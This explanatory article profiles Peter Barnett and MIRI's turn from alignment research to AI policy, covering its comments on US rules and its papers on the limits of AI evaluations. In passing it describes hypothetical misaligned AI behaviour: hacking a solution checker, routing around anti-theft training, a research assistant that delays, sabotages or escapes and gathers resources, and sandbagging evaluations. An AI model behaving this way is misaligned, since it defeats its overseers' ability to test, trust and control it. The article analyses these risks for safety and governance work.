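# Peter Barnett and MIRI's Move from Alignment Research to AI Policy

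## Why MIRI turned to policy, and how Barnett joined its new team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2023 its leaders put policy and public communication first because they had come to think that alignment research would not succeed in time. MIRI had hired Peter Barnett to do alignment research, but he became one of the first two members of its Technical Governance Team, which does technical research to support AI regulation and international agreements.

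Barnett has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago and has published on quantum optics and quantum fluids, according to his MIRI staff page, *Peter Barnett*, which lists his title as "Founding researcher". In 2022 he worked with Leo Gao in the first cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, according to the MATS profile *Peter Barnett*. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he then studied reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback. He joined MIRI in December 2022.

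### From research push to change of strategy

MIRI has changed its plans several times, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 they moved to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoner forms beliefs and pursues goals, and in 2017 to alignment projects that involved more engineering.

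In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that that last push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and writing up their views. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. The three objectives were policy, communications and research, with research likely to rank below the other two.

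Barnett came to MIRI to do alignment research two years after its leaders had given up on their main programme and before they had settled on a replacement.

### The argument for a halt

Bourgon first argues that there may be little time. In a poll that most MIRI researchers answered in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away (the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52). He also thinks current understanding of alignment falls vastly short of what smarter-than-human systems would require, that MIRI's own work had not closed the gap, and that most of the field works on problems other than the central one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of his colleagues even more pessimistic, because developers now seemed to need few further algorithmic ideas to build something dangerous.

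MIRI had long thought alignment was very hard, but it still put more hope in a technical solution because a worldwide agreement with real enforcement looked even harder. Then it became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the response to its public outreach made it more hopeful about an agreement. Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

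Bourgon concedes that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but holds that every other plan he knows of is even less likely to. The first aim is a Halt, an internationally coordinated stop to frontier AI development that would last until humanity understands these systems far better. If governments lack the will for that, the fallback is an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide to. He adds that early groundwork could prove useful after a serious but survivable AI disaster.

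The evidence that the public is receptive is thin, given how much the argument relies on it. Page views, a signed one-sentence statement and a senator's question show that people are paying attention, not that they are willing to stop a profitable industry. But Bourgon's argument requires only that policy have better odds than research, and he doesn't estimate the odds of either. To reject it, one has to show that research had better odds than he thought or that the change of strategy would itself make those odds worse, and his critics tried to show both.

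### Gillen and Barnett's case that misalignment is the default

In the same month, Barnett and his colleague Jeremy Gillen published *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024), a long technical defence of the pessimistic half of this argument. The idea was apparently Barnett's, since Gillen later wrote that he was glad "Peter convinced me to work on it with him". Gillen and Barnett state that the views are their own and not MIRI's.

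Gillen and Barnett consider an AI that could do novel science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a task beforehand, so the developers have to specify it by its outcome. The AI will also meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. It cannot have memorised an answer to each of them, so it has to find new routes to the same outcome. Gillen and Barnett call a system that does this reliably "approximately consequentialist". They define a goal as consequentialist if, once an observer knows the relevant future state of the world, knowing the AI's earlier actions gives no further information about whether it achieved the goal. The term describes how the system behaves, and they expect its internals to be a mess.

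The next step in the argument is that an AI doing new science must learn facts and skills that did not exist when its developers trained it. A human supervisor could decide what it learns, but would need to understand the problem about as well as the AI does, which would slow the work to human speed. In practice, the AI will direct its own learning and keep moving into situations unlike those it was trained on.

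That matters because developers make these systems by running a model, scoring what it does and adjusting it. Gillen and Barnett call this behavioural training, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour while it lasts. For example, an AI that solves puzzles might be able to cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. Penalising the hack may instil a rule against cheating, or it may instil a false belief that the hack does not work, in which case the AI will have no reason to hold back if it later discovers the truth. Similarly, if trainers penalise an AI for stealing while it tries to make money, it may keep the goal of making money and acquire a separate reflex against actions that look like theft. It can get round that reflex by having somebody else steal. Gillen and Barnett describe several such failures and argue that any one of them is enough.

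Gillen and Barnett use an example to examine whether a laboratory could still use a misaligned AI under guard. The laboratory wants to speed up alignment research thirtyfold with an assistant that does four hours' worth of work at a time. A researcher with a twelve-hour day then needs 360 hours of output, or 90 pieces of work. That leaves eight minutes to absorb each four hours' worth of unfamiliar science and set the next task. If the laboratory wipes the assistant's memory between tasks, the assistant spends each task catching up, but keeping the memory lets it plan across days and removes the four-hour limit that made it feel safe. Gillen and Barnett expect a misaligned system in that position to delay, sabotage or escape, then to gather resources and treat people as obstacles.

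The strongest objection is to the second step, on which most of the rest depends. In the comments on the report's version on LessWrong, a forum where much debate about AI risk takes place, a commenter named Simon compared scientific AI to a chess program, which searches hard for good moves but has no goals beyond the board. He argued that an AI rewarded for the quality of its theories or blueprints, and never for what happens in the world afterwards, might be just as harmless, because a solution that ignores the future is simpler to learn. Barnett replied that science is usually a real-world task, and that a system trained in a narrow domain can still have goals outside it, as people would if they found out they were living in a simulation. Simon answered that training on chess never rewards thinking about anything except chess.

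Gillen gave a better answer. He granted the point for formal proof search, where developers can write down what a solution looks like. But he argued that a rocket design is good only if the rocket, once built, does not explode, and that the designers of a cancer treatment can define success only by the state of the patient. That seems right for engineering and medicine. His concession is larger than it first appears, though, because the report's own examples of science on the relevant scale include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The second step therefore does not clearly apply to at least one kind of powerful and useful research.

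Another commenter argued that AI systems will gain power gradually, and that meanwhile trade and law will usually serve them better than conquest. The authors replied that they had not assumed a sudden jump. They said misaligned systems could obey the law while they were weak, and that a group of them strong enough to take over would have little reason to share with humans. The commenter doubted that such a united group would form, and the two sides did not resolve this disagreement.

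The report fits the case for policy, though less closely than its title suggests. Gillen and Barnett wrote mainly to steer safety research. They do ask developers to stop building powerful AI by behavioural training, but expect to be ignored, and they remark that a good outcome might take impressive global coordination. They also say they know of no way to survive a careless competitor's misaligned AI without a safe and powerful AI, and that they would welcome being wrong. That view fits poorly with Bourgon's plan of the same month, and Barnett has since worked on plans for the kind of alternative he could not then name. No known source shows that the report caused MIRI's change of strategy, which began in 2023, before the report came out.

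### Thiergart's dissent and the team she founded

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as research manager in the summer of 2023 and had managed Gillen and Barnett's project, wrote in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement that she disagreed with the new order of priorities. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communications, but thought research was what MIRI did best over the medium and long term, and she wanted more empirical staff. She had in mind technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards and the open question of how to regulate by measurable quantities. She wanted this work to reach government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies, and thought technical evidence would persuade them more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies than from substantial regulation within one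 to three years.

Her quarrel with Bourgon was partly one of proportion, since his third objective already included research in support of policy. In February 2024, a month after the footnote appeared, she founded the Technical Governance Team, according to MIRI's page on its members. In April Harlan Stewart, writing MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022, named Thiergart and Barnett as the whole of the team and gave a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. He listed four tasks:

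- to investigate the limits of current proposals such as Responsible Scaling Policies, in which AI companies commit themselves to stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable;
- to answer requests for comment from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the EU and the UN;
- to research amendments to those company policies, and alternative safety standards;
- to communicate with policymakers and advise them.

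This is close to the programme in Thiergart's footnote, with the same safety standards, official readers and attention to company policy. It leaves out the empirical research she wanted. Stewart also asked for proposals that would keep working as AI approaches and passes human ability, which is closer to Bourgon's concern than to Thiergart's. MIRI arguably took up much of Thiergart's dissent through this team, although neither she nor Bourgon has publicly described it that way.

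Why Barnett joined her is less clear. He is not known to have explained the move, and nothing public shows whether he asked for the post or Thiergart chose him. The closest he came to an explanation is an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which he urged people in AI safety to "reorient now towards stopping continued AI capabilities escalation". He thought they could act before they had a full plan, and he blamed their reluctance largely on deference to high-status people who would not take positions that seemed extreme. The post shows that he came to share MIRI's view of what mattered most, but not what he thought in early 2024.

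MIRI's alignment research shrank while the new team was hiring. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the end of a project to build a data set for alignment research, for which MIRI had offered a bounty of more than $1 million. The field had changed, and data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be. The same month, MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* ranked technical governance research with policy and communications, above technical alignment research. In June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time.

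MIRI called this parting ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, that he had been out of work for over a month, and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In January, Bourgon had promised to continue the alignment programmes and expand the research team. Thiergart had hoped to draw on MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use, but most of the people with that experience had now left.

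### The critics, and the premise in 2026

Some readers of Bourgon's announcement thought he had misjudged the odds that research would succeed. One guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever worked directly on the alignment problem with ideas of their own, and that many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure proved little. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest, and outsiders can't see that kind of progress until it arrives. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, in a passage that doesn't name MIRI. He writes that many people in the past badly underestimated the growth of scientific knowledge. Bourgon had already partly conceded this when he wrote that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction. But his case depends on the deadline, and past sudden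 discoveries are little evidence of whether the next one will come within nine years.

A second complaint was that MIRI's pessimism could be self-fulfilling. One commenter said it had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another reader also found MIRI's retreat demoralising, but replied that an organisation should do what it believes will work rather than continue a hopeless effort just to encourage others. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's honesty, but it doesn't show that the loss of researchers was small, and nobody in the exchange had figures.

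Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it staked its public message on the difficulty of alignment and the next few years brought progress, or something indistinguishable from it. People might then stop listening to MIRI about every other risk. A respondent from MIRI's side replied that MIRI makes other arguments as well, and that people *should* trust it less if it turns out to be wrong about alignment. The same respondent admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time. Another commenter thought MIRI overconfident and put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, but still considered that more than enough to justify a pause.

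By December 2024 MIRI was saying flatly that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Others expect to fix misalignment by trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes their case, which is that developers can correct mistakes as they go if AI keeps improving smoothly and no single new model brings a decisive advantage. Researchers already provoke misbehaviour in test models, which they call model organisms, and measure which remedies work. But they can only measure failures that somebody has thought to provoke, and Gillen and Barnett's argument concerns failures that training does not reveal. In a later comment on the report, Gillen wrote that most alignment research still seemed to him to misunderstand the main difficulties. The deadline may also have moved closer. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution,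 told an interviewer in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Tom Reed's (2026) summary of the interview, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

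## What the team told US agencies in 2024

One of the new team's first tasks was to answer requests for comment, in which a US agency publishes a draft rule or guidance and invites anyone to respond in writing. Two of the team's letters from autumn 2024 name Barnett and Thiergart as contacts. One was about voluntary guidance on the misuse of AI models, and the other was about a binding rule that would have made AI companies report to the government. Both drafts came from the Department of Commerce and followed from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

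The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. It invited comments on the whole proposal, but especially on how often companies should report, how to store the information they sent, and which models and computing clusters to cover. Comments are public, except for parts that a company marks as confidential business information.

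An agency normally has to consider the comments before it issues a binding rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. But the agency doesn't have to agree with any of the comments or follow the majority view. Comments on voluntary guidance have even less legal force, but they can still matter because lawmakers sometimes turn such guidance into law. The SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information and software companies, made this point and gave Colorado's AI law as an example.

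The team had already written to Congress on 17 May 2024, when MIRI (2024) sent comments to the office of Senator Mitt Romney, who had published a framework on extreme AI risks with three other senators. Thiergart and Barnett were again the contacts. MIRI mainly asked that developers test for "model autonomy", meaning danger that comes from the model's own behaviour even when its user is careful and means well. This is close to the misalignment problem Barnett had written about with Gillen, and the autumn drafts left less room for it.

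### The letter on misuse guidance

The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024). The draft covered deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, for example to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, but not accidents. In its reply of 9 September, MIRI (2024) accepted that limit, largely agreed with the draft's objectives, and said it looked forward to guidance on accidents and misalignment. The letter was unsigned. Barnett was a contact for it, but what else he contributed is unknown.

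MIRI's main complaint was that the draft made risk management sound more mature than it was. NIST had listed seven difficulties in measuring risk, and illustrated one by warning that a cheap early test may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. MIRI replied that tests can also understate danger, since a model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may manage another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. MIRI thought current measurements might be too uncertain to guide decisions at all, and that this could be a reason not to release powerful models widely.

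It also wanted developers to commit themselves to "red lines", capabilities at which they would halt development or limit deployment, with specific tests to show when a model had reached one. This may look odd in a letter so doubtful about tests. But a model that performs a dangerous task in a test certainly can perform it, whereas a model that fails may only have had weak prompts or tools. Red lines can therefore catch some dangerous models, though they can't clear the rest. (Barnett and Thiergart developed this point at length in a later paper.)

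Two other requests dealt with mistakes that developers discover after release. MIRI suggested that developers offer powerful models through an API, which lets customers use a model on the developer's servers, before publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can switch off an API but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. MIRI also asked for an established internal procedure for quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. This request added little, because NIST's draft already listed withdrawal among its example safeguards. The draft also advised developers to plan how they would respond to misuse, for example by restricting access, and to consider holding drills.

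### A threshold that nobody can check

NIST had advised each developer to decide what level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. MIRI objected that developers shouldn't set these thresholds alone. It said independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise them, and ideally a qualified third party would set or approve them. MIRI also wanted the thresholds stated as numbers, and gave the example of a promise not to deploy a model in any way that carries more than a 1/1000 chance of causing over 1000 deaths.

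Suppose a developer puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 and an outside critic puts it at 1 in 100. The developer's estimate is well within the limit, while the critic's is ten times the limit. Releasing the model would do little to settle the disagreement, because even if the critic is right, 99 out of 100 such releases will pass without a disaster. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1/1000 would take about 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). No developer has made nearly that many releases, and each new model differs from the last.

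The alternative is to calculate the risk from how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them, and what else would stop them. MIRI conceded that the field has no good method for telling whether a model has crossed a probabilistic threshold. The limit is therefore unenforceable by itself, because a developer can report a figure below 1/1000 and a regulator has no measurement to contradict it.

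For the most severe risks, MIRI asked for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and wanted somebody independent to assess it. The developer would have to produce the evidence and convince the assessor before release, so missing evidence would count against the developer. This would not make the evidence itself any better, and the assessor could still be fooled or too lenient. MIRI worried about developers using "unprincipled arguments" to show that they had met a threshold, and that such arguments would become standard for misalignment, where they are even weaker.

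MIRI offered the sample limit only as an illustration, but it has two other weaknesses that MIRI didn't discuss. It treats 1,001 deaths and human extinction alike, which is strange for an organisation whose main fear is extinction. A model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing everyone would pass. The limit also applies to one deployment at a time, so if developers made a hundred independent deployments, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

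Other commenters shared MIRI's doubts about measurement but drew different conclusions. SIIA, writing on the same day, also thought the science was in its infancy, but concluded that NIST should ask only for what was technically feasible and label practices without technical guidance "aspirational". MIRI saw the same ignorance as a reason to hold back powerful models. SIIA's approach gives the public the least protection from the risks that developers understand least, though SIIA was reasonably worried that a state might make an impossible practice compulsory.

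From the safety side, Schuett, Williams and colleagues also asked for safety cases from the most capable developers. They did so in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments that share the title of NIST's draft. They work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford. They opposed deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing its estimated risk with a threshold, and wanted NIST to allow thresholds based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. Their approach seems more workable given MIRI's own concession about measurement, although it still depends on tests that detect what a model can do.

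### The letter on the reporting rule

Barnett and Thiergart signed the letter of 11 October, which is the clearest evidence of Barnett's part in the team's work for agencies that year. BIS had proposed that any US company notify it every quarter if it was planning a sufficiently large training run within six months, or was acquiring or building a sufficiently large computing cluster. BIS would then send questions about training plans, security and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that the thresholds covered between zero and 15 companies at the time.

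In the letter, MIRI (2024) thought a quarterly schedule was about right but worried about training runs that a company had not planned when it last reported. It asked that companies report these promptly, for example within one business week. The rule set thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's theoretical maximum speed and 10^26 total operations for a training run. A cluster at the first threshold, working at full speed, would reach the second in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum, but even at a third of it the run would take about five weeks, so a company could start just after one report and finish before the next was due.

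Barnett and Thiergart also proposed tying the interval between reports to the typical length of a large training run, so that companies would report more often if runs got shorter. They noted that this measure might become obsolete once AI sped up AI research, or once developers got large gains from inference, the computation a model does while answering. A month earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model that performs better when it reasons for longer.

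The team answered BIS's question about storage by proposing three tiers of confidentiality. The highest would hold algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details, all of which the team wanted the government to guard as closely as weapons designs. Results of dangerous-capability tests would go in the middle tier, which BIS could share with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. The lowest would hold general, low-risk information. BIS had proposed to treat everything it received as confidential, so the scheme would have made some information easier to share while better protecting the most sensitive.

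Much of the rest of the letter is a list of questions for BIS to ask. Those about computing clusters cover location, the number and type of chips, the connections between them, power use, major customers, buyers of old hardware, and how much of each cluster's work is training. Barnett and Thiergart wanted data even on customers whose use fell below the threshold, since someone might split a large run to avoid reporting it.

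They also wanted to know how quickly an operator could turn a cluster off. They cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off. BIS would ask where operators could shut a cluster down, what steps this involved and who had authority to order it. AI developers would answer similar questions about stopping a dangerous project, and say whether they had held drills. They wrote that the questions might encourage companies to prepare, though none of this would have forced a company to install a switch.

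### What happens to a threshold of 10^26 operations

BIS's threshold for models was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. BIS planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to MIRI, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as training methods improve. The May letter to Romney's office takes the same eight-month figure from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and also applies it to the 10^26 threshold.

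In September 2024, when BIS published the rule, a model at the reporting threshold needed 10^26 operations to train. If the trend held, developers could match it with 5 × 10^25 operations after eight months, 2.5 × 10^25 after sixteen months, and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. By September 2026, a company could then train an equally capable model with one eighth of the threshold amount, without having to report it. To keep covering models of that ability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

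The halving time is an estimate from past language models, and the team has since published a much shorter one. The letter also lists reasons training compute understates what a model can do, including later fine-tuning, added software tools and more computation when the model is used. Barnett and Thiergart still wanted BIS to keep using training compute until a better measure existed, and to revise the number regularly.

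BIS had already promised to update its thresholds, but it seems to have expected to raise them, not lower them. It wrote in the Federal Register that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities" as the industry grew. Raising them makes sense if the aim is to watch a handful of leading companies. MIRI wanted to watch all companies that reached a certain level of capability, and their number would keep growing because that level gets cheaper to reach each year. The letter doesn't estimate how many companies a lower threshold would have brought in, or what reporting would have cost them.

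The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the industry-friendly objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It called computing power a poor measure of risk and wanted BIS to use performance instead. It also feared that the rule would burden open-source projects, where nobody may clearly own the model. MIRI agreed that compute was a flawed measure. In its May letter, it had hoped that capability thresholds would eventually replace compute thresholds, but it noted that nobody knows what a model can do until after training. BIS wanted notice of *planned* runs, which a performance threshold can't provide.

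METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule, as MIRI did, in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR asked for encrypted reporting and suggested specific benchmarks for biology, cyberattacks, self-replication and other dangers. It also flagged an awkward phrase about measures to "improve performance" on safety tests, since a higher score is worse on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. METR concentrated on how the government would learn that a model was dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart covered that too, but gave far more space to where the hardware was and how somebody could shut it down.

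### Letters from an organisation that wanted a halt

The team didn't ask for an international halt in either autumn letter, although that had been MIRI's first policy aim since January. The red lines in the September letter would stop one company's project, and only if that company had chosen to adopt them. In the October letter Barnett and Thiergart wrote that reporting could help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", but they didn't propose that it do so.

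The limited scope of each draft explains much of this. NIST was writing voluntary advice on misuse, and BIS was collecting information under a defence-production law. Neither agency could have stopped AI development worldwide, and both could easily have ignored a letter demanding it. The October letter in particular fits MIRI's fallback aim, the Off Switch, because a government that wants to be able to stop AI development has to know where the large clusters are and who can turn them off. It also resembles the technical work for regulators that Thiergart had argued for in her dissent.

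But an official who read only these letters would have thought MIRI cautiously supported better reporting and testing, and wouldn't have learned that its leaders thought such measures very unlikely to be enough. Bourgon's strategy relied on telling policymakers plainly how bad the situation was. The letters put the technical groundwork ahead of that message, and there is no public evidence of how Barnett and Thiergart weighed the two.

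### What became of the drafts

NIST released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. It compares with the first draft on MIRI's main requests as follows.

| MIRI's request | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of uncertainty | Seven challenges in measuring risk | The whole approach is "still nascent"; developers should allow for immature measurements |
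| Outside review of risk thresholds | Developers set their own thresholds | No advice to set thresholds; developers match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider their own risk tolerance |
| Firm red lines | In serious cases, perhaps "not develop the model at all" | In serious cases, perhaps delay development |
| Reversible deployment | Gradual access; a warning that published weights are hard to recall | The same, plus advice to consider an API before publishing weights |
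| Procedure for withdrawing models | Withdrawal is an option for "significant" misuse risk; advance plans for misuse might include restricting access | Withdrawal is an option for "sufficiently extreme" misuse risk; the advice on advance plans no longer gives restricting access as an example |

The second draft is closer than the first to MIRI's position on uncertainty and on initially releasing models through an API, but it is weaker on withdrawal and stopping development. This time NIST asked developers to explain why their safeguards were adequate, which is part of a safety case, but it didn't require an independent assessor. It also kept the example of a test that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, without adding the opposite case MIRI had raised, where a test makes a model look safer than it is.

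None of these changes can be traced to a particular letter. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* thanked more than 70 experts without naming them. The main changes it listed included more attention to open models, to other companies in the supply chain and to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. SIIA had asked for all three, but many others may have too. The AI Alliance, another commenter, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. MIRI is not known to have made any such claim.

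Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. In a later update to the company blog post *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) described the guidance as still active in August 2025.

The reporting rule got less far. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and there is no sign that BIS finalised the rule. The government no longer had a presidential instruction to ask such questions, but it kept a legal basis for asking them because the defence-production law that BIS had also relied on remained in force.

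### Later comments on US rules and bills

MIRI's next known filing with BIS was also badly timed. It concerned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of advanced AI technology to much of the world. BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports. MIRI sent its comments the next day. According to the summary in MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the comments supported the rule but dealt with export controls in general, so they were still relevant without it. They also discussed the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, which the autumn letters had not mentioned. The summary names no author, so Barnett's role is unknown.

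The team commented on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in a blog post, not a filing. The bill would make developers of the most advanced systems disclose them to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those who didn't comply at least $1 million a day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published on 7 November, praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously. It calls for the bill to also require disclosure before training and before internal use, and to include a plan for controlling superintelligence abroad, most likely through international agreements whose parties could verify compliance. The post presents these as one person's views but doesn't name the person, so it can't be credited to Barnett. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's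 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action.

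## Why Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot show that an AI is safe

The red lines in MIRI's September letter depended on AI evaluations, which test what a model can do, mainly whether it can do something dangerous. At the end of 2024, Barnett and Thiergart published two papers arguing that evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Barnett is the first author of both, though it isn't known how he and Thiergart divided the work. Both papers are conceptual and rely on other people's results rather than new experiments.

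Developers need evaluations because nobody knows beforehand what abilities a model will gain in training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted in their safety policies. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. They then devise proxy tasks, which are simpler versions of the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or pauses training until the developer has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer treats it as safe to deploy.

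To assess models that don't exist yet, evaluators test current models for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If the current model lacks the precursor, the developer trains a more capable one.

### Ten assumptions

Testing an existing model can show that it is safe only if evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, chosen proxy tasks that any dangerous model would pass, and drawn out the model's full capabilities, a step known as elicitation.

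Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the danger is a person misusing the model. Evaluators then only need to find the threats and abilities that human misusers could find. They can give themselves an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Even if the weights stay secure, the advantage may not be enough against a state's experts.

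A system that acts on its own is much harder to test. It might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or reach a dangerous goal without the skill that the proxy task measures. Evaluators would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, but a misaligned model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumptions about proxy tasks and elicitation for such a system.

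Forecasting a future model takes seven assumptions, which fall into three groups.

| What has to be true | The assumptions | Barnett and Thiergart's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tests work | Evaluators have covered the next models' threats; the proxy tasks measure the precursors; evaluators fully elicit the precursors | Developers can't yet justify the first for misuse, and can't feasibly do so for autonomous systems; the other two are about as hard as for existing models |
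| Precursors give a warning | The dangerous capability can't arise without the precursor; the gap between them is wide enough to catch the precursor first | Nobody can rigorously justify either at present |
| The forecasts are right | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable; they can turn this into accurate predictions | Tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly; forecasters have no track record |

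Suppose a precursor appears at a certain amount of training compute and the dangerous capability at three times that amount, while the developer tests after every fourfold increase. A test just before the precursor appears finds nothing, and by the next test the model is dangerous. The developer can be sure of catching the precursor first only if the gap between the two is at least as wide as the step between tests, and nobody knows how wide the gap is. Developers can also cross the gap without extra compute by using better algorithms.

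Barnett and Thiergart propose that any regulation relying on evaluations should require developers to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that might help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, the developer provided no list of assumptions, or the experts found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Developers could still run tests without meeting this standard, but couldn't cite the results as evidence of safety.

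### What a success and a failure prove

The following month, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, as MIRI's letter to NIST had already implied. A model that fails a task might still succeed with better tools, further training or more attempts.

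Their main example comes from computer security. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets someone write more data into a block of memory than it can hold, so the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can exploit such flaws, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, tested the same model on the same flaws and got 71% in one attempt and 100% in ten.

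In Meta's version, the model received a whole source file and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt and tools to browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. A checker automatically confirmed whether an attempt had worked. For a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, much of the improvement came from one sentence in the prompt telling it to find a flaw and exploit it. With the tools and twenty attempts, the model scored 26% before that sentence was added and up to 72% afterward.

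Barnett and Thiergart describe GPT-4 Turbo's figures as shares of flaws exploited, but the figures are average scores that include partial credit. Their description makes the original result look better than it was. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's test, the models, including GPT-4 Turbo, earned points only for partial solutions and didn't fully exploit any flaw.

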